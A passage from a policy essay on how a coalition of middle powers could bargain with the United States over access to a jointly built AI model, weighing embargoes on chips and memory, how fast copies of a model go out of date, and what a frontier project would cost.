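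Leicht proposes a similar threat, which he calls a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, its members would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. He aims the threat partly at Nvidia, which would suffer directly and has influence in Washington. This could make an embargo work faster than the table suggests, since Nvidia's investors would probably react to the announcement, well before any factory ran short. But the embargo would commit much of the members' bargaining power to one dispute, and Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance warns that such leverage may work only once.

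### How fast a copy becomes outdated

A local copy is a good substitute only until newer models are much better, and that now happens sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the company's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

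Suppose a copy loses value steadily and is useless once newer models are ahead of it by a year's progress at the old pace. It would last 12 months at that pace and six months at twice that pace. The harm to the eight then starts near zero and rises to $6 billion a month by the end of the copy's useful life. If that life is *T* months, the eight lose 3*t*²/*T* billion dollars in the first *t* months. The table applies this formula to the two months and 20 days it takes the memory embargo to cost the United States $10 billion.

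| Pace of progress | Useful life of a copy | Loss from using an old copy | Total with South Korea's lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 12 months | $1.8 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | $3.6 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Four times as fast | 3 months | $7.1 billion | $12.4 billion |

Conceding costs the eight $12 billion. At today's pace of progress they do better to hold out, but if the pace doubled again, they would do slightly better to concede. Faster progress therefore favours whoever has the newest model, even when everyone starts the dispute with the same weights.

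Whether the pace will double again depends on why it rose. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suspects a simpler cause. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. If so, copies would keep going out of date at about today's rate, and the last row of the table would be too pessimistic.

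*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's own figures to compare how well 13 of the company's models predict a fixed set of text from its code. The error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that much of the delayed progress then arrived at once. Even a one-time jump would matter to a member cut off just before it, because a single release could make that member's copy of the model outdated.

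Losing the model also slows work on the next one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI may be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She works backwards from the doubled pace of progress. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, so researchers must be finding new methods two to three times as fast as before. Finding a new method takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of each, so a two- to threefold gain requires a four- to ninefold labour speed-up. She raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas also get harder to find.

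The same formula gives a rough estimate of how a cutoff would affect the eight. With half of the compute, they would find new methods at 71% of the former speed if they had their own copy of the model, and at 22% if they had no AI help. They could use models that anyone can buy or download, so the figure without a copy would be between the two. Even with those models, a member that lost the joint model would fall behind faster in building a replacement.

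### With the United States or without it

MacAskill wants chip-supplying states inside the project because each has something the United States needs. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that countries outside a government-led AGI project could preserve the balance of power and get access to the model weights by threatening war or restricting chip components. But they also think that the first project to build AGI could gain an overwhelming advantage if its systems improved fast enough and nobody checked it quickly. An embargo that took two months to hurt the project would be too slow a check, because at the pace METR measured, AI systems would improve in those two months almost as much as they previously did in four.

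The United States could also leave and manage without the other members. It would lose their money, many of their researchers and the compute they host, though that compute is small beside its own. Leicht doubts that economic ties restrain the present administration at all. Writing just after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, he argues that the officials behind it had not seriously considered its effect on allies. If he is right, mutual dependence did not influence their decision. A later administration might consider the consequences more carefully, but the treaty would have to last through both administrations.

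Leaving the United States out would remove the fastest threats, since Washington would not host the computers or give orders to the company running the model. Washington could still withhold chips, and the members could withhold lithography machines. Both threats work slowly, so they would balance each other much better than a chip embargo balances a sudden loss of access.

That balance would take time to establish. Leicht's project would begin on rented compute, and for about the first 18 months it would use paid foreign AI agents to help with the research. An American company could cut off either within a day. His most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Without South Korea, they could not embargo memory chips and would have to rely mainly on ASML for leverage.

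The greater doubt is whether such a project could reach the frontier. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. This includes $275 to $300 billion for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion to keep the support of voters and local industries. He expects a model a few months behind the leaders soon after the first clusters open, and perhaps a frontier model two years after the launch. If the whole frontier advanced at the pace METR found at Anthropic, it would make nearly four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in those two years. Leicht does not expect governments to attempt the project.

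Abecassis and colleagues had argued more hopefully seven months earlier that bridge powers needn't match American spending, because DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France had come fairly close to the frontier for much less. They also argued that a partnership could concentrate on research and ignore short-term profit. Leicht answers this kind of argument by pointing out that the famous low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it, the later stages of training or the AI agents that do much of the research.

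Leicht makes the stronger argument about cost. The blueprint relies on five planned EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each, about a sixth of the number he thinks necessary. It assumes that a leading training run costs about $1.1 billion in 2026, although its notes mention that Anthropic's chief executive expected $5 to $10 billion.

The two sides also disagree about the value of a project that falls short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment would still have some value, because the members would be left with researchers, data and computers. Leicht thinks a project that is permanently second isn't worth having as an answer to American control. The blueprint partly supports Leicht's view, since it says that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the members' vulnerability.

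The bargaining rule suggests that both are too strict about this, because a weaker model could let the eight hold out long enough for their own threat to work, even if it didn't make them independent. Suppose the eight had no copy of the project's weights but did have a model of their own that was two thirds as useful. A cutoff would then cost them $2 billion a month instead of $6 billion. By the time the memory embargo had cost the United States $10 billion, the eight would have lost $5.3 billion, or $10.7 billion with South Korea's lost sales, which is still less than the $12 billion cost of conceding.

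Middle powers could begin with something cheaper than a $500 billion project. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, replies to Leicht that they should first form a coalition to pool their leverage. They would then find out whether they could hold together before spending the money, and if they could, the same alliance could later build a frontier model. Leicht told Tom Reed in an interview for 80,000 Hours that he would prefer a supply chain that joins the United States and its allies, with each doing what it does best, though he admits that many forces are pulling the other way. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, want middle powers to compete on putting frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. This would probably make them richer, but they would need a fallback even more because each month of a cutoff would do more harm.

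European governments have now taken a small step towards building models together. They have agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that should open in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is well under 1% of Leicht's budget, so it might pay for part of a fallback model, but hardly for a frontier one.
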